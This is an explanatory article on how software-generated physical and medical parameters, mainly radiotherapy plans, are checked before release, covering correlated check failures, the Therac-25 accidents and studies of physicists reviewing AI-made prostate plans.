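# Checking AI-Generated Parameters Before a Physical or Medical Action

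## How a machine-set value is checked before it is acted on

Many machines now act on numbers chosen by software. Planning software works out the beam settings for a course of radiotherapy, a pump sets a patient's insulin dose from a glucose reading, and language models have begun to write driving commands for a rover on Mars. Such a number, which may be a dose, position, voltage or speed, is a *parameter*. The software that proposes it is the *generator*, which may be a learned model trained on examples or a conventional algorithm that follows equations and rules written by people. Before a parameter has a physical effect, it normally goes through a *release*, the step at which checked parameters may reach the machine. Most checks happen around that step, because an error caught after release may already have hurt someone.

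### From input to action

A radiation treatment plan is calculated from the dose a physician prescribes and a scan of the patient's anatomy. If the scan belongs to another patient, or somebody has outlined the tumour in the wrong place, even a flawless calculation will produce a wrong plan that looks normal. The calculation itself can also fail. A conventional program may contain a coding error or apply an equation outside the range where it holds, and a learned model may be used on a patient unlike any in its training data.

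An *independent check* does not share the generator's method, data or assumptions, so that one fault does not affect both. A check may be only partly independent. A second program that recomputes the dose with different physics is independent in method, but if it reads the same scan, it will also pass a plan based on the wrong patient's scan. A *simulation check* runs the proposed parameters on a software model of the machine before release (engineers call a detailed model of one particular machine a *digital twin*). People also check the values, but they are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

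The released plan then goes to the treatment machine, and the transfer can corrupt it. A field may drop out, an old version may load, or a late correction may reach only part of the machine. Checking the plan before the transfer therefore can't confirm that the machine received it correctly.

A machine can receive a correct value and still act wrongly if its *calibration* is off. Calibration is the comparison of an instrument with a known reference and the correction of any difference. In August 1996 the San Juan de Dios hospital in San José, Costa Rica, changed the cobalt source in a radiotherapy unit, and a mistake in calculating the new dose rate led to overdoses for 115 patients before it was discovered five weeks later. At least 13 of them died of radiation injuries. Recalculating a treatment plan with the same dose rate would not have revealed the mistake. Positions depend in a similar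 way on *registration*, which means finding the transformation that lines up two coordinate systems, such as those of a scan and the patient's body on the table. If the registration is off by a centimetre, the correct dose goes to tissue a centimetre from the target.

Finally, conditions can change, as when a patient shifts or has lost weight since the scan. Checks made before release cannot respond to such changes, but a *runtime monitor* can, because it keeps checking during the action and can stop or change it. Stopping is easy in radiotherapy, where the machine can switch off the beam, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. It needs a *fallback controller*, a simpler and trusted controller that takes over when the system rejects the generator's output.

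Several mechanisms enforce the result of a check. A *hard limit* allows no exceptions, while a *soft limit* gives a warning that the user may override. An *interlock* physically or logically prevents an action unless set conditions are met. For example, a door switch keeps the radiation beam off while the treatment room door is open. A *deterministic gate* is fixed code that sits between the AI and the machine and blocks any command that breaks stated rules.

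### Safe bounds and the right value

A check can test whether a value lies within safe bounds or whether it is right for this patient or task. Suppose a pump has a hard limit of 10 units of insulin, the patient needs 2, and the software proposes 8. The proposed dose is within the limit but would still endanger the patient. Conversely, an unusual patient may need a dose that looks excessive, which is why designers make some limits soft, meaning that users can override them.

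Checking that a value is within bounds is easier than checking that it is right. Bounds are few and rarely change, and a simple circuit that shares nothing with the generator can enforce them. To judge whether a value is right, a checker must know the prescription, the anatomy or the terrain, and it usually gets that knowledge from the same records the generator used. The check that is easiest to make independent is therefore the less informative one. A formal proof does not remove this difficulty. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in its review of what can stand in for a physical test, points out that a verified program can still act unsafely if it observes the wrong state.

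Two rates describe how well a check works. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong parameters that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct ones that it lets pass. Both matter because errors are usually rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposed values are wrong, a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9 of the wrong values and about 50 of the correct ones. A user who investigates every alarm will then find nothing wrong about five times out of six, and may stop investigating. Sensitivity is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody knows how many errors the check missed. A *hazard test* measures it by planting known errors and counting how many the checkers find.

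### What several checks are worth

Safety-critical systems use several checks because no single check catches every error. In radiotherapy, physicists' chart checks catch roughly 60% of errors. Three independent checks that each caught 60% would together miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of errors.

Now suppose that 30% of errors are undetectable by any of the three checks, perhaps because they lie in an input that every check uses, and that each check catches six sevenths of the remaining 70%. Each check still has a sensitivity of 60%, but the share of errors that passes all three is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or 30.2%.

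| Number of checks | Errors let through if independent | Errors let through if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30.0% |

Testing the checks one at a time cannot distinguish the two columns, because their values in the first row are the same. Distinguishing them requires running the checks on the same errors and measuring how often they miss the same one.

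Reliability engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one fault, such as a wrong input, defeats several checks at once. Their "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this measure to AI systems that review other AI systems. In the example, each check misses 40% of errors, and 30 of those 40 percentage points have a common cause, so the beta factor is 0.75. The paper also uses a standard formula for the effective number of reviewers, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the actual number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Here ρ is about 0.64, so the three checks are equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks.

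*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) covers a more general case, in which the probability α that a check accepts a particular wrong answer varies because some errors are harder to detect than others. The probability that *k* checks all accept a wrong answer is then E[α^*k*], the average of the *k*th powers. The independence formula uses the *k*th power of the average instead, which underestimates this probability whenever α varies and there is more than one check. This happens because an error that reaches the fourth check has already passed three, so the errors that reach later checks tend to be harder to detect.

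Han's numerical example starts with half the answers wrong and with checks that catch 70% of errors on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts. After five checks, the formula that assumes independence predicts that 0.24% of accepted answers are wrong, but the true figure is 4.7%. After ten, the formula understates the error rate by a factor of about 3,000. Errors that every check misses also limit how much checking can help. If 30% of errors are of this kind, adding checks can improve the odds that an accepted value is right by at most a factor of 1/0.3, for example from 9 to 1 to 30 to 1.

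These results describe a model that Han tested on synthetic data. The model reduces everything the checks share to one number per error, but the direction of the effect does not depend on such details. Extra checks also reject correct values. Han shows that, past some number of checks, adding more can lower the share of accepted values that are correct, if the checks reject correct values at a higher rate than the errors that keep passing. A fair measurement of the checkers needs to use the generator's own mistakes, because checkers may catch errors invented for a hazard test but miss the ones the generator tends to make.

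### Why separate checks fail together

Giving the work to separate people or programs does not make their errors independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program, meant to be put to a vote, would fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program from one specification without communicating, and their versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence predicts. People with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and language models seem to do the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five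 programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a software comparison of two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. The software computed seven counts twice, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a database built from them, and reported that every pair agreed. Three of the seven counts were wrong. One was 932, but a later check against the objects' histories gave 220. Both calculations imported the same list of status codes, along with a rule that counted any code not on the list, including "docked" and "exploded", as "still in orbit".

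Rovai then asked three language models to write an independent check of that count. Of 75 attempts, 72 reproduced the wrong number, and when the request included the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 still did. These results come from one pipeline and one family of errors, so the rates should not be generalized far. Returning to the catalogue's documentation to check what the codes meant did uncover the mistake, but Rovai's first correction, 261, was also wrong.

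### The Therac-25

The standard historical example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. A single programmer wrote its software in assembly language, and none of it was learned from data. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files.

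The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evens out the beam absorbs so much of it. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electrons. The basic hazard of a machine with two modes is a strong beam with the wrong equipment in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and with independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL, the manufacturer, left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks in place of many of the interlocks. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

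On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared to give a patient 180 rads of electrons (the rad is a unit of absorbed dose). She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

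Leveson and Turner explain that the software stored the mode and energy in a shared two-byte variable. One task used one byte to position the turntable, while another used the other byte to look up the beam settings and then spent about eight seconds setting magnets. Because of a coding error, this second task detected edits only during the first part of those eight seconds. The operator finished her correction before the eight seconds were up, and the task missed it. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam settings stayed at those for X-rays. The software apparently contained no check that the two were compatible. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The patient died five months after the accident.

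From the operator's console, little seemed to have happened. "Verified" was supposed to mean that the values set by hand in the treatment room matched those typed at the console. But operators had complained that typing them took too long, so AECL let them copy the values across with the return key, which removed most of the point of comparing them. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the concentrated beam had saturated the ion chambers that measured it, which made them read low. The error message was "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine explained as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low.

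The machine classified the event as a pause, which the operator could clear with one keystroke. She had cleared many such pauses with no ill effect (a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key and the patient received a second burst. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken. The operator was nominally a check on the machine, but she had no accurate information to check it against.

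Three weeks later, a second patient at Tyler received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. He first measured about 804 rads, but then realised that his ion chamber had saturated too.

The Therac-20 had the same coding error as the Therac-25, but it also had independent protective circuits, which the Therac-25 lacked. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever a new class of students began making and correcting mistakes at the console. The circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt.

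Fixing one software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine would not have prevented every overdose. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, who had been prescribed a total of 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000 because of a different error. A counter that could not exceed 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a setup routine, and when it was zero the software skipped its check of the turntable. The beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for a guide light. After an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant had recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, but the manufacturer, AECL, had not installed one.

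AECL's final plan of corrections, in July 1987, included that sensor and a hardware circuit to shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse. The circuit has no information about any patient's prescription, so it can check only whether a pulse is within safe bounds. But because it works independently of the software, it protects against errors that nobody has yet found. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software, and that a program's harmless record on one machine is little evidence that it will be safe on another. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which reintroduces a common cause of failure.

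### Time, people and reversibility

How thoroughly a machine-set value can be checked depends on the time available. Before a radiotherapy plan is used, there is time for a second program to recalculate it and for a physicist to measure the result. A power grid controller may have only seconds, which is enough time to apply fixed limits and a fallback but not for people to discuss the value.

How well a check works also depends on whether a person takes part and what that person can see. Someone who knows the patient or the site may notice that a value is wrong even though it falls within the permitted limits. Someone who sees only what the generator reports about itself, like the operator at Tyler, has no independent way to spot the error.

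The checks needed also depend on whether the action can be undone. An operator can usually return a cooling plant to its old setting, so a runtime monitor that detects trouble after a few minutes may be enough. A rover can stop in the middle of a drive, but nobody can go and free it if it gets stuck. A radiation dose cannot be undone once delivered, so nearly all the protection has to come from the checks before release.

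## Radiotherapy plans made by AI: what human reviewers catch

Clinics review every radiotherapy plan before the first session. Medical physicists do much of this work, opening the plan in the planning software and comparing it with the physician's instructions. They used to review plans made by colleagues, but increasingly the plans come from software with little human help. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston have measured how well physicists review such plans, using the center's own automated system, the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA).

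### From a scan to a treatment plan

Planning starts with a CT scan of the patient in the treatment position. On each slice, a physician or a program outlines the target and the nearby organs that the radiation should spare. The planner sets dose goals for each outlined region, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the beams until the calculated dose is as close to those goals as it can get. Learned models are used mainly for outlining, which Chow (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*, describes as the most mature use of AI in planning. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two thirds of respondents reported using AI outlining routinely.

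The RPA, which MD Anderson is developing for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, combines these steps. In the prototype for prostate cancer, a user uploads the scan and fills in a form called the service request, specifying which parts to treat (the prostate, the seminal vesicles beside it, the pelvic lymph nodes), the dose, the number of sessions, and the safety margins. Once someone with a radiation oncologist's access rights approves the form, the software outlines the organs and produces a plan for an arc treatment, in which the machine rotates around the patient while reshaping the beam.

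The *clinical target volume* (CTV) is the tissue the physician wants to treat, including any that may contain too few tumour cells to see. Its position varies from day to day because the bladder and rectum fill and empty and the patient lies slightly differently on the table each time. Planners therefore enlarge the CTV by a few millimetres to get the *planning target volume* (PTV), and aim the prescribed dose at that. The distance between the two surfaces is the *margin*. If it is too small, part of the target may fall outside the high-dose region on some days, and if it is too large, the bladder and rectum receive more radiation than they need to.

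The RPA uses Eclipse, a commercial planning system, to do this enlargement by ordinary geometry. A wrong margin therefore comes from a person entering the wrong number, which the software applies exactly, and not from a learned model. The form accepts only numbers within a permitted range, but that range has to suit many clinics, so it includes margins that are wrong for a particular one.

### Planted errors in prostate plans

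Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, ran a hazard test to see whether physicists would notice these errors. They used the RPA to make plans from the scans of 20 men with prostate cancer. Ten scans were typical of their clinic, and ten came from a public collection of difficult anatomy, which gave the reviewers other problems to consider.

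The study's planning directive called for a dose of 60 gray (Gy) to the prostate, with a margin around it of 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm in every other direction. Fifteen plans followed the directive. Three others had a 3 mm margin in every direction, one prescribed 66 Gy, and one had both mistakes.

Five physicists with three months to ten years of clinical experience reviewed the plans in RayStation, another commercial planning system. They had the directive but not the service request or the user guide, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers often don't read such documents. Nobody told them to look at margins. They reviewed ten plans in the first phase and ten in the second, where the name of each PTV also stated whether its margin was standard. After seeing the results, the researchers added a third phase, in which the physicists reviewed the first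 ten plans again with an extra outline drawn 5 mm outside the CTV for comparison.

Wrong doses were fairly easy to catch. Court and colleagues report that the physicists found 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. (Their list of cases shows two wrong prescriptions but their text counts three, so the percentage is hard to recompute.)

The physicists did much worse on margins. Two of them didn't comment on the margin of any plan, so they missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins (specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%). The least specific reviewer flagged 18 of the 20 plans, which is only slightly better than flagging every plan.

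Together, the five physicists caught 12 of a possible 20 wrong margins. This 60% average happens to match the usual figure for a physics chart check, but it is misleading because each physicist caught either all of the errors or none. Years of experience did not predict which physicists caught the errors.

Two of the three physicists who checked margins used an on-screen measuring tool. Margins are awkward to measure this way because they are distances between two curved surfaces in three dimensions, and the planted error was only 1 mm at the back of the prostate and 3 mm elsewhere. The third physicist rebuilt the PTV in RayStation and compared the two versions. This checks the geometry independently, but different planning systems enlarge the same shape slightly differently, and rebuilding the margins led to many false alarms. Court and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect agreement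 within 1 mm, so such a comparison needs a tolerance of about that size.

Neither added cue helped. The physicists seem not to have looked for margin information in the PTV's name. Two of them flagged fewer correct plans in the second phase (specificity rose from 50% to 75% for one and from 13% to 50% for the other), but the patients were different, and eight correct plans per phase are too few to attribute the improvement to the names. In the third phase, even correct plans did not match the extra outline, because a correct prostate PTV would lie 1 mm inside it at the back and 1 mm outside it elsewhere. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them in that phase, but only after learning that margins were at issue.

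### A good plan for the wrong target

The dose figures did not reveal the wrong margins either. Reviewers judge a plan largely by the dose to the PTV, and one standard measure is D98%, the dose that at least 98% of the volume receives. The plans with wrong margins met the directive's D98% goals for the PTV that the software had drawn. Court and colleagues then measured the same plans against the PTV that the directive called for:

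| Region | Required D98% | Median for the PTV used in planning | Median for the correct PTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

The optimiser shapes the dose to fit the planning target volume (PTV), and the reviewer's statistics are calculated from the same PTV. One wrong entry for the PTV margin therefore affects both the plan and the statistics used to judge it. Recalculating the dose would not reveal this common-cause failure. The shortfalls look small, and the prostate should still receive its dose on a day when the patient lies exactly as planned. Harm would occur on days when the target moves beyond the smaller margin.

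### What false alarms cost

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 plans, of which 20 have a wrong margin (a rate chosen only for illustration), and catches every error. At a specificity of 63%, the best in the study, the reviewer would also flag about 363 of the 980 correct plans, so 20 of the roughly 383 flags would be right.

| Specificity | Wrong plans flagged | Correct plans flagged | Share of flags that are right |
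|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 20 | 853 | 2% |
| 31% | 20 | 676 | 3% |
| 63% | 20 | 363 | 5% |
| 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

For each flag, somebody has to measure again or ask the physician, and a department that gets 19 flags for every real error will probably stop acting on them.

The study's rates are imprecise because it included only five physicists from one hospital and four wrong margins. Two of the five skipped the margin check, but the true share among physicists could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to change their conclusion, since the result was negative. That seems right for the narrow claim that a clinic cannot count on this check. The study did not cover reviews by oncologists or radiation therapists, who might catch some of the errors. But reviewers may look less carefully in a clinic, where wrong margins are presumably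 far rarer than the study's one plan in five.

### Earlier tests of the approval steps

The same research group had already tested the steps at which users approve the system's inputs. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) chose the errors to test from a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). In an FMEA, a team lists the ways a process can go wrong and scores each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and the likelihood that it will escape notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. A wrong prescription scored 9 × 6 × 3, or 162, and a badly outlined target scored 5 × 9 × 6, or 270.

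The participants believed they were testing how easy the software was to use, and nobody told them that the cases might contain errors.

| Task | Reviewers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the service request | 4 residents | Wrong dose, wrong lymph nodes | 75% |
| Approve it on a redesigned form | 5 other residents | The same | 100% |
| Approve the CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | Cropped image, misplaced reference point, misplaced isocentre (the point the machine rotates around) | 87% |
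| Approve the outlines | 1 physicist | Missing slices, one side of the target deleted | 50% |
| Approve them after a software repair | The remaining physicists | Missing slices | 0% |

The paper's abstract differs slightly, with 83% for the CT task and no errors found in the outlines.

The original service request showed the lymph nodes for three targets in one dense list, and two of the four residents missed the error in it. Nealon and colleagues redesigned the form to separate the left side of the neck from the right, and all five new residents found both errors. The change makes sense, but the evidence is weak. If the layout made no difference and two of the nine residents were going to miss the error anyway, there would be a one-in-six chance that both were in the first group.

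In the CT task, four of the five therapists caught all three errors. The fifth also noticed them and explained the danger of each out loud, but was distracted and approved every scan.

Reviewers did worst at catching errors in the outlines. The researchers had deleted ten slices from a target, which left a gap that anyone scrolling through the images could see. The software should have warned of large edits, but a bug suppressed the warning for the first physicist. The others missed the gap even after the bug was fixed. They said that they had treated the upload as a chore, that the PDF report was very long, and that questioning a physician's outlines was not their job. They still rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5. Nealon and colleagues concluded that this step should not count as a check on outlines, and that the radiation oncologist must review them before approving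 the plan.

These results also show that an FMEA's scores, which are informed opinions, can be wrong about what people will notice. The team had rated the lymph-node error the easiest of the seven to detect, with a score of 2, but half of the first residents missed it. At least four of the five therapists caught the cropped image, which the team had rated the hardest, with a score of 8.

### Reviewing outlines that a machine has drawn

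Automation bias may explain part of this. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) point out in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* that automation removes some human errors but also removes people who could catch other errors because they were actively involved in the work. A physician correcting a finished outline of a target can skim slices they would have to look at if they drew it by hand.

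In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the organs of 15 prostate patients by hand and, two months later, corrected outlines drawn by a commercial AI model. The researchers measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 is a perfect match. The oncologists' agreement on the clinical target volume (CTV) rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the model's help. But against a reference drawn jointly by three experts, the corrected outlines of the CTV and rectum were generally no more accurate than the hand-drawn ones.

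The oncologists agreed more at least partly because they had started from the same drawing, so their agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, though the oncologists may also have judged the remaining differences too small to matter. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, found that the accuracy of supervised outlines in bladder cancer also depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's outlines before correction.

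### What the professional guidance asks for

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) asked its Task Group 275 to decide what a plan review should cover. The group's report, *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy* (Ford, Conroy and colleagues, 2020), used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify 112 high-risk failures for the review before ordinary photon or electron treatment, and recommends checks for them. An improper planning target volume (PTV) margin is among the ten riskiest. According to Court and colleagues, the report acknowledges that physicists often find margins very hard to review and suggests automated tools for checking them.

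The AAPM also publishes a minimum standard, *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021). Under this standard, the radiation oncologist is responsible for approving every target volume, but a planner may create the PTV from clearly written instructions. The RPA replaces those instructions with a number on a form.

Reviewers' practice varies a good deal. *AAPM task group report 275.S* (Schofield, Conroy and colleagues, 2023) analysed the task group's 2016 survey of 1,370 people in the United States and Canada. It examined 22 high-risk checks on which practice differed between groups of respondents. For 19 of them, respondents who said staff could always discuss errors openly were more likely to perform the check. The survey cannot show whether openness causes better checking.

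In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) compared the task group's list of failure modes with two years of incident reports from their own department in New York. The physicist's initial plan check caught 10 of 32 reported errors in beam settings, but 14 of 16 cases of treatment planned for the wrong side of the body. At a daily meeting to review outlines and prescriptions before planning starts, staff caught 61 of 83 wrong target doses. Undetected errors do not appear in such reports, so the true rates must be lower. Ten of the department's physicists judged that the daily meeting would also catch wrong margins, but the reports contained too few cases to test this. A system that goes from scan to finished plan without a pause leaves no obvious place for such a meeting.

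### Checklists

In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) asked eight physicists to review ten RPA plans in their usual way. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist. Half the plans in each set contained an error, such as a dose scaled too high or too low. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone used the checklist in the second round.

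Most of the physicists complained that the list was too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items that dealt only with the RPA's output. They then randomly assigned 14 residents to work with or without it. Those with the list found 70% of errors, compared with 53% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The list also could not make up for missing knowledge. When the planned target covered the wrong lymph nodes, only one of the six residents with the list noticed, and none of the eight without it did.

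Nealon and colleagues counted the errors found but did not report how many correct plans the reviewers flagged, so the effect of a checklist on false alarms is unknown. They also did not plant any wrong margins among the errors. A checklist item on margins would presumably have prompted the two physicists in the 2026 study who ignored margins, but it would not have helped the three who already checked them and could not tell correct margins from wrong ones.

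### Automated plan-check scripts

A script can compare numbers faster and more consistently than a person. The scripts with published lists of checks use fixed rules, not machine learning. One of these, described in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026), takes about ten seconds to compare more than fifty values in the planning system with those in the department's treatment records. It found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans about to go to a physicist, and in 37.1% of another 159 plans that physicists had already approved.

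Most of the errors found before physics review were minor, such as scheduling a different type of X-ray image from the one prescribed. The two groups contained different plans, so the difference between the percentages does not measure what the physicists had corrected. Still, the script found many things the physicists had missed, including gaps in outlines, the same error that went unnoticed in the 2023 hazard test. People still have to judge whether the outlines are good, the planner used the right scan, and the plan reflects what the physician intended.

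*Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) examines a script used with standardised documents and checklists at the Cleveland Clinic. Planners had to run the script, because the physicist would return any plan that lacked its summary page. Reported planning errors fell from 3.4% of plans in 2013–2014 to 1.5% in 2015–2018, and serious and near-miss errors fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. These rates are far lower than those of Semeniuk and Wroe because they count only what staff chose to report after the physicist's check. The before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the script's effect from the effects of other changes. In 2017 the clinic replaced five of its six treatment machines, and the error rate rose from 0.8% to 1.9% before falling again as the team wrote new rules.

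Staff do not always use a plan-checking script as its designers intended. *Implementing an Automated Plan Check in a High-Volume Radiotherapy Department* (Schouenberg, van Elmpt and colleagues, 2026) describes a script in Maastricht that found errors in 33% of 1,228 plans. At first staff used it for only 37% of plans. Use rose above 90% once the department built it into the workflow and dropped the manual checks it duplicated. Staff then began running it on treatment types it was not approved for, up to ten times a week, unaware of the risk. Targeted training stopped this.

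### Choosing among the remedies

After the 2026 test, the participants discussed what might work better and ranked six proposals: default margins set by each clinic, alerts when a user enters a margin, checklists, automated verification, clearer expectations during training, and warnings in the user guide. The ranking reflects their judgement rather than measured results. The evidence for these and the other remedies is uneven.

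| Remedy | Tested on any planning errors? | Tested on wrong margins? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer layout of the form | Yes, with nine residents | No |
| Margin stated in the PTV's name | Yes | Yes, no clear benefit |
| Reference outline for comparison | Yes | Yes, no benefit |
| Checklist | Yes, more errors found | No |
| Automated script | Yes, in routine use | No |
| Default margins | No | No |
| Alert when the user enters a margin | No | No |
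| Training and user guides | Not separately | No |

Training looks like a weak main defence. In the checklist study, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents went through all the training material, even though they had volunteered for a study of the system. In Maastricht, only half the staff completed a mandatory online course, despite repeated reminders.

The case for default margins is the strongest, because a user who doesn't have to enter a number can't enter it wrongly. A wrong default would affect every patient until somebody noticed, as the wrong dose rate did in Costa Rica, but a clinic can check one default very carefully when it installs the software, which it cannot do for every form. An alert would then appear only when a user departed from the default, while that user knows the intended value and can correct the entry at once. If alerts became frequent, users would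 learn to click past them, as they do with infusion pumps. MD Anderson is building both default margins and alerts into the RPA.

A script could catch this error by measuring the distance between the CTV and the PTV at thousands of points. A tolerance of 1 mm would allow for differences between planning systems but still reveal an error of 3 mm. The published lists of checks for the Cleveland script and for Semeniuk and Wroe's include no such measurement. A script that did measure it would need to take the intended margin from the clinic's own directive. If it used the service request, where the user entered the wrong margin, the PTV would match and the script would miss the error.

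## Radiotherapy dose: recalculation, measurement and patient positioning

In March 2005, Scott Jerome-Parks was receiving radiotherapy for throat cancer in New York. The first four sessions went as planned. A physician then asked for a revised plan to spare some organs near the tumour. Over the next three sessions, the machine gave him 39 Gy, or 13 Gy a session, when about 2 Gy is usual. He died in 2007.

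*Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009), a report by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), reconstructs the failure. The planning software, which used conventional algorithms, produced a sound revised plan. It then began saving the plan in three parts: the intensity pattern of the beams, a reference image, and the positions of the metal leaves that shape each beam. The intensity pattern reached the database's holding area, but the image did not, and an error message offered to save the changes before the program closed. The operator pressed "Yes", the program froze, and the operator apparently forced it to quit. The database was left with the new intensity pattern, part of the image and no leaf positions.

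Seconds later the operator opened the plan on another workstation, which calculated a dose distribution from the intensity pattern and saved it without a warning. The treatment machine uses leaf positions instead. The file contained none, so the machine left the collimator open.

The hospital required a physicist to review the revised plan and staff to test it on a phantom, a block of material that stands in for the patient. ICRP could not establish whether a physicist reviewed it. Staff had tested the original plan before the first session, but they tested the revised plan only after using it for three sessions, and the fault was then obvious. ICRP notes that a department may follow its procedures for new plans but skip them for changes to existing ones.

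### The numbers in an approved plan

A linear accelerator fires its beam from a gantry that rotates around the patient. The beam passes through a multileaf collimator, two banks of thin metal leaves that slide in and out to shape the beam. An approved plan lists the gantry angles, the position of every leaf at each angle and the number of *monitor units* to deliver. Monitor units are counts from an ion chamber in the head of the machine. Physicists calibrate the chamber so that one unit corresponds to a known dose under reference conditions, commonly a hundredth of a gray in a tank of water.

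In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), the collimator's leaves move during treatment to create an uneven dose pattern, and in arc treatments the gantry turns at the same time. The leaves cover much of the field at any moment, so a modulated beam needs many more monitor units than an open one to deliver the same dose. In New York, the machine delivered the monitor units meant for a small moving gap with the collimator wide open.

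One arc can involve thousands of leaf positions, which no reviewer can judge by eye. Reviewers mainly assess whether a plan suits the patient. Other checks must confirm that the plan's numbers will produce the dose shown on the screen and that the dose will reach the right place.

### Calculating the dose again

An independent dose calculation uses a second program to recalculate the dose from the finished plan. That program normally reads the same scan and outlines as the planning system, so it cannot reveal errors in them. To be useful, it must have its own algorithm for converting monitor units into dose and its own *beam model*, the mathematical description of the machine's beam, including how much radiation leaks through the collimator leaves and around their tips. Otherwise, any errors in a shared beam model would affect both calculations.

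Monte Carlo programs simulate individual particles, while faster methods add up precomputed patterns of how energy spreads through tissue. *Clinical implementation of a secondary dose calculation system for patient-specific quality assurance* (2025) compared one program of each kind with a clinic's planning system on 140 clinical plans. On average, more than 98.5% of points agreed within the study's tolerances. Differences were larger in tests on a model of a human chest, where the low density of the lungs makes dose hard to calculate. Averaging the two programs' results gave a closer match to the planning system, though this does not prove that either calculation is correct.

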